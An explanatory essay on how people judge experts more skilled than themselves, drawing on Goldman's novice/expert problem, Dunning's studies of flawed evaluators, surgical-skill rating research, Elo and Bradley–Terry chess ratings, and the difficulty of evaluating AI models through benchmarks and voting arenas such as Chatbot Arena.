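# Recognizing expertise you cannot match, from chess ratings to peer review

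## The problem of judging someone better than yourself

People regularly have to judge the work of someone more skilled than they are. Patients choose surgeons, juries weigh the testimony of engineers, and the organisers of a chess tournament rank players who would beat them easily. Philosophers use the term "novice/expert problem" for the question of how someone without expertise can tell which claimed expert to trust.

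One surgeon may recommend an operation for a patient's back pain while another, looking at the same scans, advises physiotherapy. The patient cannot read the scans. Since December 2018, people in Germany with statutory health insurance have had the right to a free second opinion before certain operations, which now include spinal surgery. *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* (May, Bruch and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 22 specialists about the scheme. One of them, an ear, nose and throat doctor, said that when the two opinions differ, "in the end, the patient cannot judge who is right."

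Doctors often disagree about spinal surgery. Lenza, Buchbinder and colleagues (2017), in *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, followed patients in São Paulo whom a surgeon had told to have spinal surgery. Two doctors at another hospital examined each patient again without knowing the surgeon's diagnosis or plan, and a panel of senior spine surgeons took the cases where both favoured surgery or could not agree. Of the 425 patients who completed the process, the second hospital recommended surgery for 143, but the same operation for only 66 of them. It advised 235 to try treatment without surgery and found no spinal condition in 47. The study covered one hospital over one year, and rates of agreement vary widely. A review, *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, found agreement on the need to operate in anywhere from 0% to 83% of cases. The São Paulo figures also don't show who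 was right, because the second assessment, though more thorough, was still an opinion.

### Goldman's question

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gave the problem its standard modern form. Goldman traces the worry to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman considers novices who lack the time, money or ability to become experts before they must decide, and asks whether they can, "while remaining novices", have good reasons to believe one expert over a rival. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind, which Goldman thought too bleak. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good her eyesight is, without having his own opinion about who did it.

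A surgeon is better placed than a novice to assess another surgeon, because she can compare her colleague's judgments with her own. Grundmann's *Experts* divides the novice's difficulty into telling real experts from false ones and telling which of two disagreeing experts is better. The patient with back pain mostly has to choose between two real experts.

Goldman was writing about people who claim to know things, and he set aside those whose expertise lies in doing something well, such as violinists and billiards players. Grundmann puts chess players in that group too. Goldman concedes that the boundary is not sharp. Surgeons, for example, need both kinds of expertise because they decide whether to operate and also perform the operation.

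### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice might use to judge experts: the arguments the experts offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (people who assess the experts), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices are at their weakest when they judge experts by their arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when the novice lacks the knowledge to tell whether it is true, and exoteric when the novice can check it. Most of the premises in a surgeon's argument are esoteric, and so is the question of how strongly they support her conclusion. But the patient can observe how two surgeons respond to each other's objections. If one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, Goldman counts that as some sign of greater expertise, though an inconclusive one, since a practised debater can make the same impression.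 Grundmann gives it no substantial weight, arguing that a quack might do as well as a competent expert, or better.

Agreement from other experts looks stronger, but its strength depends on how they came to agree. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes: a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. He makes the point with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the claim that the patient needs the operation, and let X and Y be the events that two surgeons each endorse it. Hearing both endorsements multiplies the odds of H by

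P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

Suppose each surgeon endorses the operation for 80% of the patients who need it and 20% of those who do not. One endorsement multiplies the odds that a patient needs the operation by 4. If the other surgeon examines the patient independently and agrees, the odds go up by another factor of 4, making 16 in all. But if he goes along with his colleague 90% of the time, whether she is right or wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1, and the patient learns nothing from it. So a small group of independent experts can outweigh a large group of followers. Real second opinions are not always independent. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, a review, describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, according to which doctors giving second opinions avoided reporting minor discrepancies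 to protect their relations with the referring physician.

Credentials count as appraisals by meta-experts, because a degree or licence records the judgment of people who already know the field. The German scheme relies heavily on credentials. A doctor who gives second opinions must be a specialist with at least five years of full-time practice and hold either a post-doctoral lecturing qualification or an examiner's certificate. Eder and Brössel conclude in *Experts* that credentials are the only strong indicator laypeople can readily apply, and that they permit only a coarse estimate. That is little help to the patient, whose two surgeons are both fully qualified. Informal appraisals may be worse. The family doctors in *Factors Associated With Primary Care Physician Decision-making* judged surgeons largely from anecdote, although a surgeon's reputation correlates poorly with measured quality.

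Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Surgeons have interests too, and one gynaecologist whom May and colleagues interviewed feared losing patients to a second-opinion clinic. Evidence of interests helps most when only one of the two experts has something to gain. A bias across a whole profession is much harder to spot, because the meta-experts are likely to share it.

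Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best source of evidence, but scoring an expert's past answers requires knowing which were right, and a novice does not know the field. He answers that the same statement can be esoteric (only experts can assess it) at one time and exoteric (novices can check it) at another. When Goldman wrote, an ordinary person could only have guessed whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have a method the novice lacks, and the novice can know this without learning the method. Similarly, anyone can see whether a repaired car starts. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

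Some surgeons' records are public. *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice* describes report cards from PHC4, a Pennsylvania state agency, covering each heart surgeon who performed at least 30 bypass operations in the reporting period. They show whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients was higher than expected, as expected or lower, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Often no such record is available, and a juror cannot leave the courtroom to compile one. Grundmann objects that many disciplines make no predictions a layperson could check, and he trusts agreement among scientists more than track records. Eder and Brössel answer that a track record can also include proofs, new data or discoveries about the past, though they accept that laypeople often cannot interpret it.

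### Ranking, measuring and accepting an answer

A patient can use surgeons' records to judge which one generally does better, but not whether her own spine needs the operation. Experts with excellent records can be badly wrong on a particular question. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that HIV causes AIDS. Ranking performers is therefore a different task from accepting or rejecting a single answer, and measuring how far one performer is ahead of another is a third task. In chess, the three are easy to distinguish.

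An organiser who barely knows the rules can rank ten chess masters without understanding their moves, by having them all play one another and adding up the points.

If one player beats another ten times out of ten, we can tell who is better but not by how much, because a large gap and an enormous one would both produce that score. Elo ratings, which are computed from game results, measure that gap on a scale, and they do it best when the weaker player sometimes draws or wins.

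Suppose a grandmaster proposes giving up the queen, the most powerful piece, and a club player has to decide whether the move is sound. The grandmaster's rank makes a sound move more likely, but grandmasters blunder. If the sacrifice forces checkmate in two moves, the club player can confirm it by checking every possible reply. He learns very little about the grandmaster's strength, though, because plenty of weaker players would have found the same move. If the reward is a slight advantage twenty moves later, he cannot check it and has to rely on rank.

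### How good is the judge?

Any method of judging expertise needs testing for reliability and validity. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines reliability as the extent to which scores are consistent across different occasions, different editions of a test or different raters. Validity is the extent to which a score reflects the skill it is meant to measure. Two judges who both scored surgeons on hand speed would agree closely, so their scores would be reliable even if speed did not help patients.

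*Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which 149 volunteers who had never rated surgery before rated videos of surgeons removing a prostate on a robotic simulator. Some of the surgeons were novices who had never operated with a robot, some knew the robot but not this operation, and some performed the operation regularly. Two experienced surgeons rated the same videos. None of the raters knew whose work they were watching, so reputation could not sway them. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the volunteers agreed with one another at 0.29 and the two surgeons at 0.61. Asked after each video whether they would trust the doctor to operate on them, the volunteers said yes to the novices 49% of the time and to the most experienced group 52% of the time, a difference that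 chance could easily produce. The two surgeons' ratings did separate the novices from the most experienced group, though not from the middle group.

The raters saw only the first five minutes of each simulated procedure, and there were only two experts. Earlier studies using simple exercises had found that lay crowds could pick out the best and worst performers, so the failure may be specific to complicated procedures or to surgeons who are closer in skill.

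Experts' ratings of surgeons can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, so they need to be compared with what happens to patients. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) collected one video from each of 20 Michigan surgeons who perform weight-loss operations, and at least ten fellow surgeons rated each video blind. Complications occurred in 14.5% of patients treated by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, against 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016) used ratings from the same Michigan programme and looked at patients a year after the operation. Patients had lost about the same share of their excess weight whether their surgeon was in the top quarter (67.2%) or the bottom quarter (68.5%). The ratings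 are valid evidence about early complications but poor evidence about weight loss, so any claim that a score is valid should specify the outcome.

Judging is much easier with an answer key, because anyone can mark work against known right answers. A child can grade a grandmaster's solutions to chess problems by comparing them with the solutions page. But someone had to be able to write that page, and nobody has an answer key for treating the patient's back.

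AI systems have made this problem pressing because they now produce mathematical proofs and computer programs that many of the people grading them could not have written. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on matching the model's answer exactly to a stored one, which works only if someone knows the right answer. Another language model did some of the scoring in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and human raters did in 13.0%. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Philosophers disagree about whether to treat an AI system as an expert to trust or an instrument to test. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that it could be both.

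Views on how to judge people better than oneself depend partly on profession. The philosopher Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that using Goldman's five kinds of evidence as Goldman intended would itself take expertise. Chess federations judge players by their results, and many people who rank AI models do the same with models. Researchers who analyse chess games by computer think a weaker grader can rank stronger players from their moves. Connoisseurs of art and wine trust a trained eye or palate. Licensing bodies want institutions to vouch for a performer through examinations and supervised practice, and scientific journals ask other specialists to read the work.

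## The view that only an expert can recognise an expert

Goldman traces his question to Plato's discussion of the doctor and the quack, which is bleaker than Goldman's own treatment. In the *Charmides*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC, the Athenian politician Critias suggests that self-control is a "knowledge of knowledge" that lets someone tell what he and other people know and do not know. Socrates says this would be a great thing, because people would do the work they understood and leave the rest to those who understood it, and households and cities would run without mistakes. But he doubts that such general knowledge could pick out an expert.

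1. To recognise a doctor, it is not enough to find out that a man knows something. You have to find out that he knows medicine.
2. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge in its subject, which is health and disease.
3. So you have to examine the man on health and disease, and check whether what he says is true and what he does is right.
4. Nobody can check either of these without knowing medicine.
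5. Therefore only another doctor can tell a doctor from a quack.

Socrates extends the conclusion to every other craft. The dialogue ends without agreement on what self-control is, so it is uncertain whether Plato accepted the argument.

One objection to this view is that a layman can ignore what a doctor says and watch whether his patients recover. A defender of the view can reply that many illnesses pass without treatment, and that good doctors lose patients too, especially if they take the worst cases. Pennsylvania's report cards on heart surgeons adjust for how sick each surgeon's patients were, but making that adjustment takes medical knowledge, so a layman who reads the cards is still relying on doctors.

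### Judges with gaps in their own knowledge

In Plato's argument, a person either knows medicine or doesn't. The psychologist David Dunning has studied the more common case of a judge who knows part of a subject, which he calls the "predicament of the flawed evaluator". After reviewing the research in *On Identifying Human Capital*, Dunning (2015) concluded that most people who judge expertise have flawed expertise themselves, so they overlook both their own incompetence and genius in other people.

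Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported an early experiment on judging others in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. Several weeks later, the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter returned and each marked five other students' papers. The correlation between each marker's marks and the true scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none, averaged 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. The strong students' marks were wrong by about 1.8 questions per paper and the weak students' by about 3.5.

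The weak students could tell good papers from bad ones to some extent, but they did not lower their estimates of themselves after reading papers that were mostly better than their own. On average, they had guessed that they were at the 61st percentile, when their scores put them at the 10th. The strong students, who had underestimated themselves, raised their estimates.

A further experiment in the same paper tested whether knowledge itself makes the difference. Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic puzzles, then taught a randomly chosen half how to solve such puzzles. All the students then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong. Among those who had originally scored in the bottom quarter, the trained students marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, and the untrained students 3.5. The training let students see mistakes they could not see before. Very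 short training was enough for logic puzzles, but a leaflet could not teach a patient enough to judge surgeons in the same way.

In a SmartPlanet *Q&A*, Dunning described a later study of whether people recognise the best performers. Participants took a logical reasoning test, then saw other students' completed tests, with scores from very low to perfect, and estimated how many answers each student had got right. They recognised a student with about four right out of 20, but on average they thought a student with a perfect score had got only 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for accurate estimates made no difference. Dunning thinks people assume their own answers are right, so they count a better performer's different answer as a mistake.

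Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could explain. Suppose each question has five possible answers, and a judge marks an answer right whenever it matches her own. She gets a fraction p of the questions right and the performer gets a fraction q. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong answers, the expected share of matching answers is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / 4.

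On a test of 20 questions, three judges would then give these marks on average:

| Performer's true score | Mark from a judge who is guessing (4 right) | Mark from a judge with 12 right | Mark from a judge with 16 right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

All three judges agree about the weakest performer and disagree about the best, which is the pattern Dunning described. The judge with 12 right puts the performers in the correct order, but she badly underestimates how far ahead the best one is and rejects eight of that performer's 20 correct answers. So a judge with partial knowledge may be able to rank performers without being able to measure the gap between them or assess single answers. A judge who is only guessing cannot even rank them. The volunteers who rated videos of simulated robotic surgery were in much the same position.

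Even the ranking depends on the performers' mistakes being independent of the judge's. The judge with 12 right answers would give full marks to a performer who made exactly the same eight mistakes, and would rank that performer above the one with the perfect score. Shared mistakes like these are called correlated errors, and they distort the ranking more than ignorance does.

Adding judges can make a group less likely to choose the best idea. Dunning warns in a review that organisations may rely on the "wisdom of crowds" when too few people can identify the best idea. If each judge has a 40% chance of picking the better of two proposals, a majority of three independent judges picks it 35% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 25%.

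### How far to trust the experiments

Most criticism of Dunning's work concerns what people believe about themselves. One critic reports in Fortune (2023) that nearly 80% of the unskilled students his team studied estimated their own ability fairly well. He argues that Kruger and Dunning showed only that most people think they are better than average. Other critics call the effect a statistical artefact. Some people land in the bottom quarter of a test through bad luck, so their estimates of themselves look inflated even if they are sensible. Dunning replies in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026) that there are established ways to correct for such noise and that other researchers have applied them.

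The artefact is much less of a problem for the experiment in which students marked other people's papers. If luck had put some able students into the bottom quarter, they would have marked well and made the two groups look more alike. That experiment's weaknesses are its subject and its small size, with 36 markers and five papers each. For the work on top performers, the interview gives averages but no sample sizes, so 12 or 13 out of 20 is a rough guide.

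Logic puzzles may also exaggerate the problem. In the 1999 experiment, the bottom quarter of participants solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten but thought they had solved 5.5, because a wrong answer to these puzzles looks obviously right. In all these studies, participants marked finished answers and could not ask the better performer to explain them, whereas a patient can ask a surgeon for an explanation.

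### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen tries to identify the fields in which outsiders have no help in recognising experts. He says such a field must be "subtle", meaning that it has no test of expertise whose result an average adult could read, and isolated, meaning that it is not linked to any field with such a test. Nguyen calls this kind of field a cognitive island, where, he writes, "You already have to be an expert to find the experts."

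An outsider cannot tell good particle physics from bad, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors produce power and that bombs explode. Outsiders can therefore judge the field by the results of work that relies on it, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls indirect calibration. Once they have grounds to trust the field as a whole, they also have some reason to trust its licences and its rankings of its members.

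Nguyen's main candidates for islands are ethics and art. A person with no moral sense would not recognise good moral advice. Someone who doesn't understand free jazz cannot hear what makes a performance brilliant, so outsiders can easily call the whole genre a fraud. Nguyen also thinks that no other field depends on the results of ethics, and that only other listeners rely on a jazz critic's judgments. He does not try to prove that either field is an island, and he allows that a field can be more or less of one. High-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been what he calls a cognitive swamp, where tests existed but outsiders found them very hard to interpret.

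The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that moral experts are of no use to anyone as advisers, because other experts can identify them but don't need their advice, and the people who do need it cannot identify them. Nguyen replies that this divides everyone into complete novices and finished experts, when most people are somewhere in between. Trained musicians, for example, often ask one another about singing teachers. A man who knows that he misjudges racial matters can rely on a friend whose moral judgment he has found sound in other matters, provided that people with good judgment in one part of ethics tend to have it in the rest. Nguyen accepts that Cholbi's argument holds for complete novices, but points out that hardly anyone is a complete novice in ethics, though many people are in music.

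If a partial expert rates advisers by how often they agree with her, nobody can come out better than she is, as in the marking example. Nguyen's solution is to look at how the agreement came about. Suppose an academic adviser keeps raising arguments that a student had not thought of, and on reflection she usually finds them better than her own. She ends up agreeing with him, but because the better arguments came from him, she has reason to think he knows more. Similarly, a friend may point out details in a painting that a viewer had missed and can now see for himself. Dunning's participants had no chance to change their minds in this way. The method requires the judge to be able to follow a good argument once she hears it, and a persuasive adviser with bad arguments could leave her with the same impression.

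Nguyen himself worries about people who start out wrong. They use their existing judgment to choose advisers, who confirm and extend it, and then use the result to choose the next advisers. He calls this a runaway echo chamber. One of his examples is a man who admires "pick-up artists", instructors who teach men to lie to women and manipulate them into sex. If he takes them as moral guides, their approval will make him worse and less likely to listen to anyone who objects. This can happen even if he checks his views with other people as conscientiously as someone with good judgment does.

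The formula Goldman used for endorsements shows how fast confidence can grow. Suppose the man consults three people chosen because they share his view, and treats each as an independent witness whose agreement multiplies the odds that the view is true by 4. He will think the odds have gone up by a factor of 64. They should not have changed at all, because he would have heard the same three endorsements whether or not the view was true.

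Listening to everybody may not correct a person's mistaken beliefs. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people let everyone influence them. This led to true beliefs only when those who were right also tended to be more confident. Otherwise it favoured beliefs that were already entrenched.

On an island, even someone who has found a good adviser cannot use her to settle a disagreement. The philosopher Sarah McGrath observes that there is no equivalent of an eye test for moral judgment. Two people with different moral outlooks will choose different experts, or rank the same experts differently, and neither can show the other who is right. Nguyen thinks this problem cannot be solved as long as the field remains an island. His argument is about what can happen, and he offers no data on how often it does. The same process also improves the judgment of people who start out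 more right than wrong.

### Does it take expertise to use Goldman's criteria?

Climate change is not an island by Nguyen's standard, because outsiders can test some of the claims about it. Levy argues that novices still cannot tell who the experts are. He goes through Goldman's criteria and finds that in a lasting public dispute, applying each one requires answering a question that only an expert could answer.

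A novice may be able to see that experts agree without being able to tell whether their agreement is good evidence. People who reject the consensus on climate change usually admit that it exists and put it down to groupthink. To decide whether they are right, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists ought to rely on one another. Some reliance is normal in science, since a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and co-authors often cannot repeat each other's work. The right amount differs from field to field, and outsiders do not know what it is. Goldman's example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says is easier to judge, because the followers are clearly not independent witnesses.

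Track records raise similar difficulties. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether she needed them. To find out, she would have to compare many drivers with similar habits who had been randomly assigned to different mechanics. In larger disputes, experts may disagree about what happened. By one estimate, the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, while other research finds that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession.

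The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson relied most on credentials to identify experts. In 2011 she proposed a hierarchy in which a doctorate outranks a master's degree, an active researcher outranks someone who only has a doctorate, and a winner of major grants and prizes ranks higher still. A novice with only a high-school education and internet access is supposed to be able to apply her criteria. Levy replies that in lasting disputes, people on both sides have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of the campaigners who cast doubt on mainstream science. During the pandemic, opponents of the COVID vaccines cited the credentials of Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology.

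Novices who already hold a wrong opinion need such criteria most and are probably the worst at using them. They lack the background knowledge to tell a relevant credential from an irrelevant one, and they have a motive to discount the experts who contradict them. Levy mentions one proposed remedy, that novices examine how they choose experts. This may help people who suspect they are biased, but the man in the echo chamber doesn't suspect that he is.

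Levy compares the novice who judges between experts to a physicist who pronounces on epidemiology. Philosophers call this epistemic trespassing and treat the resulting verdicts as unreliable. Levy argues that if experts are unreliable outside their own fields, novices should expect to do no better. The comparison is not exact, because the physicist tries to answer the scientific question, while the novice only chooses between people who have answered it. Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one.

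Levy says people use Goldman's criteria all the time to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, so he does not dismiss the criteria as useless. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust a scientist with a degree from one, and a climate sceptic does the same with the institutions he trusts. Goldman had hoped the criteria would show which of the two was trusting well, but Levy thinks they cannot, since both are applying them as carefully as could be expected. He proposes changing the signals people receive, so that reliable sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims.

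Levy's examples are all disputes that have lasted, often because well-funded campaigners worked to keep them going. He says that disputes tend not to persist when a track record is easy to read. So his argument is strong for climate change and vaccines, but it is little help in estimating how often the criteria settle a question before anyone notices it.

### Where outsiders manage well enough

Everyday reliance on experts mostly works. Passengers board aircraft whose design they cannot assess, and drivers find competent mechanics without being mechanics themselves, which they could not do if Socrates' conclusion held for every craft. Levy and Nguyen both accept that such reliance mostly works, and Levy agrees that people gain knowledge by trusting experts.

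The pessimists' argument is weakest in fields with a test whose results outsiders can judge. Nguyen's examples include weather forecasting, car repair and axe-throwing, where the axe either hits the target or misses. Aeronautical engineering as a whole passes such a test because planes rarely crash, so outsiders have a reason to respect the licences that engineers grant one another. Some tests are harder for outsiders to apply, and checking up on an accountant, for example, may take a little algebra.

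A field can have a public test for one part of its work and none for another. The brake pads are one example. Back surgery is another, because a patient can tell whether the pain has gone after the operation but not whether it would have gone anyway. In chess, the result is a public test of the whole game.

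## The view that results should decide: chess ratings and model rankings

A chess organiser can rank players far above his own level because the rules settle who won. Anyone who knows how the pieces move can confirm a checkmate, and a clock shows when a player has run out of time. A win scores 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

The players do the difficult judging. A grandmaster's subtle mistake may look fine to everyone else in the hall, and it harms the grandmaster only if the opponent sees how to exploit it. Each player's moves are therefore tested by someone of similar strength, who has hours to look for mistakes and every reason to find them. The organiser benefits from expertise he lacks, but the results don't reflect a weakness that no opponent finds.

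### How Elo ratings work

Adding up points is fair when everyone plays everyone. Most chess players never meet, and someone who scores 7 out of 9 against beginners may be weaker than someone who scores 3 out of 9 against grandmasters. Around 1960 the physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system that allows for the strength of the opposition, and the international chess federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, A's expected score in one game is

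E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

The expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. If player A is rated 300 points above player B, A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−300/400)), or about 0.85. Over 100 games, A should score about 85 points, perhaps from 75 wins, 20 draws and 5 losses.

After each game, the federation adjusts the ratings by comparing the result with the prediction:

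new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A).

Here S_A is A's actual score and K is a constant that controls how fast ratings move. Suppose K is 10, A has 2700 points and B has 2400. A gains only 1.5 points for a win, because A's expected score was already high, but drops 3.5 points for a draw and 8.5 for a loss. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

The starting ratings don't have to be right, because the rule corrects errors as games are played. If A averages 0.90 against B, A will gain about half a point per game, and the gap will widen until it reaches 382 points, where the formula predicts 0.90.

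Elo's formula is a version of a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Their model gives each player a strength s, and A's chance of beating B is

s_A / (s_A + s_B).

Setting s equal to 10^(R/400) turns this into Elo's formula. With a 300-point lead, A is 5.6 times as strong as B, so the odds are 5.6 to 1. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1. Chess federations update ratings as games come in, because players improve and decline. Statisticians fitting the Bradley–Terry model usually take all the results at once and find the strengths that make them most probable. This method suits AI models, because a fixed version does not improve between contests.

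Both methods assume that one number is enough to describe a player, which implies that odds multiply. If A is a 3 to 1 favourite against B, and B is a 3 to 1 favourite against C, then A should be a 9 to 1 favourite against C. This assumption lets readers of a rating list compare players who have never met.

### What a rating leaves out

Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only differences. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) rank language models and set the average rating at 1,000, which they explain is only a reference point. If the members of two chess clubs never played outsiders, both clubs could have an average rating of 1500 even if one were full of beginners and the other full of masters. Their ratings could be compared only if some members of each club played members of the other.

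A rating can also change meaning when the pool of players changes. If talented newcomers join with low ratings and then improve, they take points from established players who are as good as ever. The pool of AI models changes much faster. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, call a population of models a very volatile reference point and propose using the world's human population instead. On their scale, the difficulty of a problem is −log_B(p), where p is the share of people who could solve it and B is a base chosen for each ability. With a base of 10, a problem that one person in a thousand can solve is at level 3. They estimate p by asking a language model to extrapolate from people who took a test, such as the pupils in the PISA school surveys, to everyone else. The scale has no level for a problem that no human can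 solve, so it is least useful for the most capable systems.

Another proposal does without a reference population. In Hernández-Orallo (2026), *Artificiality's First Exam*, the examiner starts from a rule, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and shows the examinee only the beginning of the list it produces. The difficulty, in bits, is

−log₂(probability of the rule's wording, given the list) + log₂(steps needed to apply the rule).

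A small language model supplies the probability. The examiner starts with the rule, so it can set questions that no current model can answer and still have the correct answers. Twelve models took the test, and the correlation between a question's difficulty and their success on it was −0.79. The number of bits is only an estimate, since the search might have missed a simpler rule, and the test measures only the ability to spot patterns.

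Draws cause a different problem. Suppose one chess engine wins 6% of its games against another, loses 2% and draws 92%. It wins three times as often as it loses, yet its average score is only 0.52, which corresponds to a lead of 14 Elo points. Without draws, winning three games for every loss would give a lead of 191 points.

Detecting such a lead also takes many games. In a 100-game match the expected result is six wins, two losses and 92 draws. If two equally strong engines played eight decisive games, the split would be at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. If two engines never made a losing mistake, they would draw every game and share a rating, even if one was much better at setting problems for weaker opponents.

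### Ranking engines that no human can beat

The best chess engine would now win nearly every game against the world champion, so a match between them would reveal little about how far ahead the engine is. Engine testers therefore have the programs play one another. The volunteers who run the Computer Chess Rating Lists, for example, publish ratings computed from large numbers of games between engines.

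A chain of closer contests can measure a gap that a direct match cannot. Suppose one engine averages 0.90 points per game against the champion, a second averages 0.90 against the first, and a third averages 0.90 against the second. Each step adds 382 rating points, so the third engine is rated 1,145 points above the champion and would be expected to score 99.9% against him. The testers don't need to understand any of the moves, but the odds must multiply as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and enough games must be decisive. The Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running computer tournament, reduces the number of draws by starting games from lopsided openings, which each engine plays from both sides.

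In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim considers what would have happened if researchers had tracked the progress of chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade the programs' moves. Manheim starts in 1970, when the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster, and thinks the grades would have roughly matched the programs' real strength for decades. They would have started to fail in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. A decade later, when every engine was better than the best humans, the grades would have meant nothing.

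A grandmaster playing chess engines could not necessarily have told a slightly superhuman one from a vastly superhuman one. Games between engines avoided this problem and also showed how slowly the gap between engines and humans opened. According to Manheim, engines did not become far better than the best grandmasters until about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

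Most fields have no such contest. If an AI system finds a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one, a test based on radiologists' labels will count the finding as an error. Following up with the patient a year later could show that the system was right, but Manheim doubts that anyone would check. Treatment is even harder to judge, because doctors would reject a better prescription that looked wrong to them and never learn how it would have turned out. Accident figures measure how safe self-driving cars are, but the cars have to obey the speed limit, so the figures would not show whether they could drive much faster than people and still be safer.

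The chess story supports Manheim's view that expert opinion has a limit, though it does not show exactly where that limit is. Some researchers believe that even a grader weaker than the players can rank them from their moves. Manheim's examples are also thought experiments, so they do not measure how often evaluators reject a superior answer. But they do show that chess organisers can decide who won without asking anyone's opinion, while hospitals have no comparable method.

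### When people vote on the winner

Public "arenas" for language models try to create a contest where none exists. In Chatbot Arena, the best-known one, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its organisers turn the votes into a ranking using the same mathematics as chess ratings.

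The difference is that a voter takes the place of checkmate. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B 95% of the time, but only one voter in five can tell. If the other four vote at random, A wins

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59

of the votes. A is still first, but its lead shrinks from about 510 Elo points to 63. Now suppose those four voters choose the more attractive answer, and that B's is more attractive 65% of the time. A's share falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.47, and B comes first. Collecting a million votes would only make the wrong ranking more certain, because the voters' errors are correlated.

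Zilinskas and colleagues looked for such preferences in 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They added style features to a Bradley–Terry model to compare styles while controlling for which model wrote each answer. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning. The equivalent figures were 17% for more varied vocabulary and 8% for greater length. On the Elo scale, the advantage was about 18 points for bold text and 27 for vocabulary.

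Those effects are modest for a single answer, but the models' scores are close enough that they can change the rankings considerably. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the arena's live leaderboard in July 2026, the site's own adjustment for style moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

Adjusting the ranking may remove real differences in quality, because a clear layout can be part of a good answer and better models may write more clearly. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with scores on tests that do not use votes. Across 38 models, the raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the fully adjusted ranking at 0.64. Adjusting for formatting alone slightly lowered the correlation on all seven measures they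 used, by amounts that chance could explain. Settling which ranking is more accurate would take an experiment that varied the presentation and kept the content the same.

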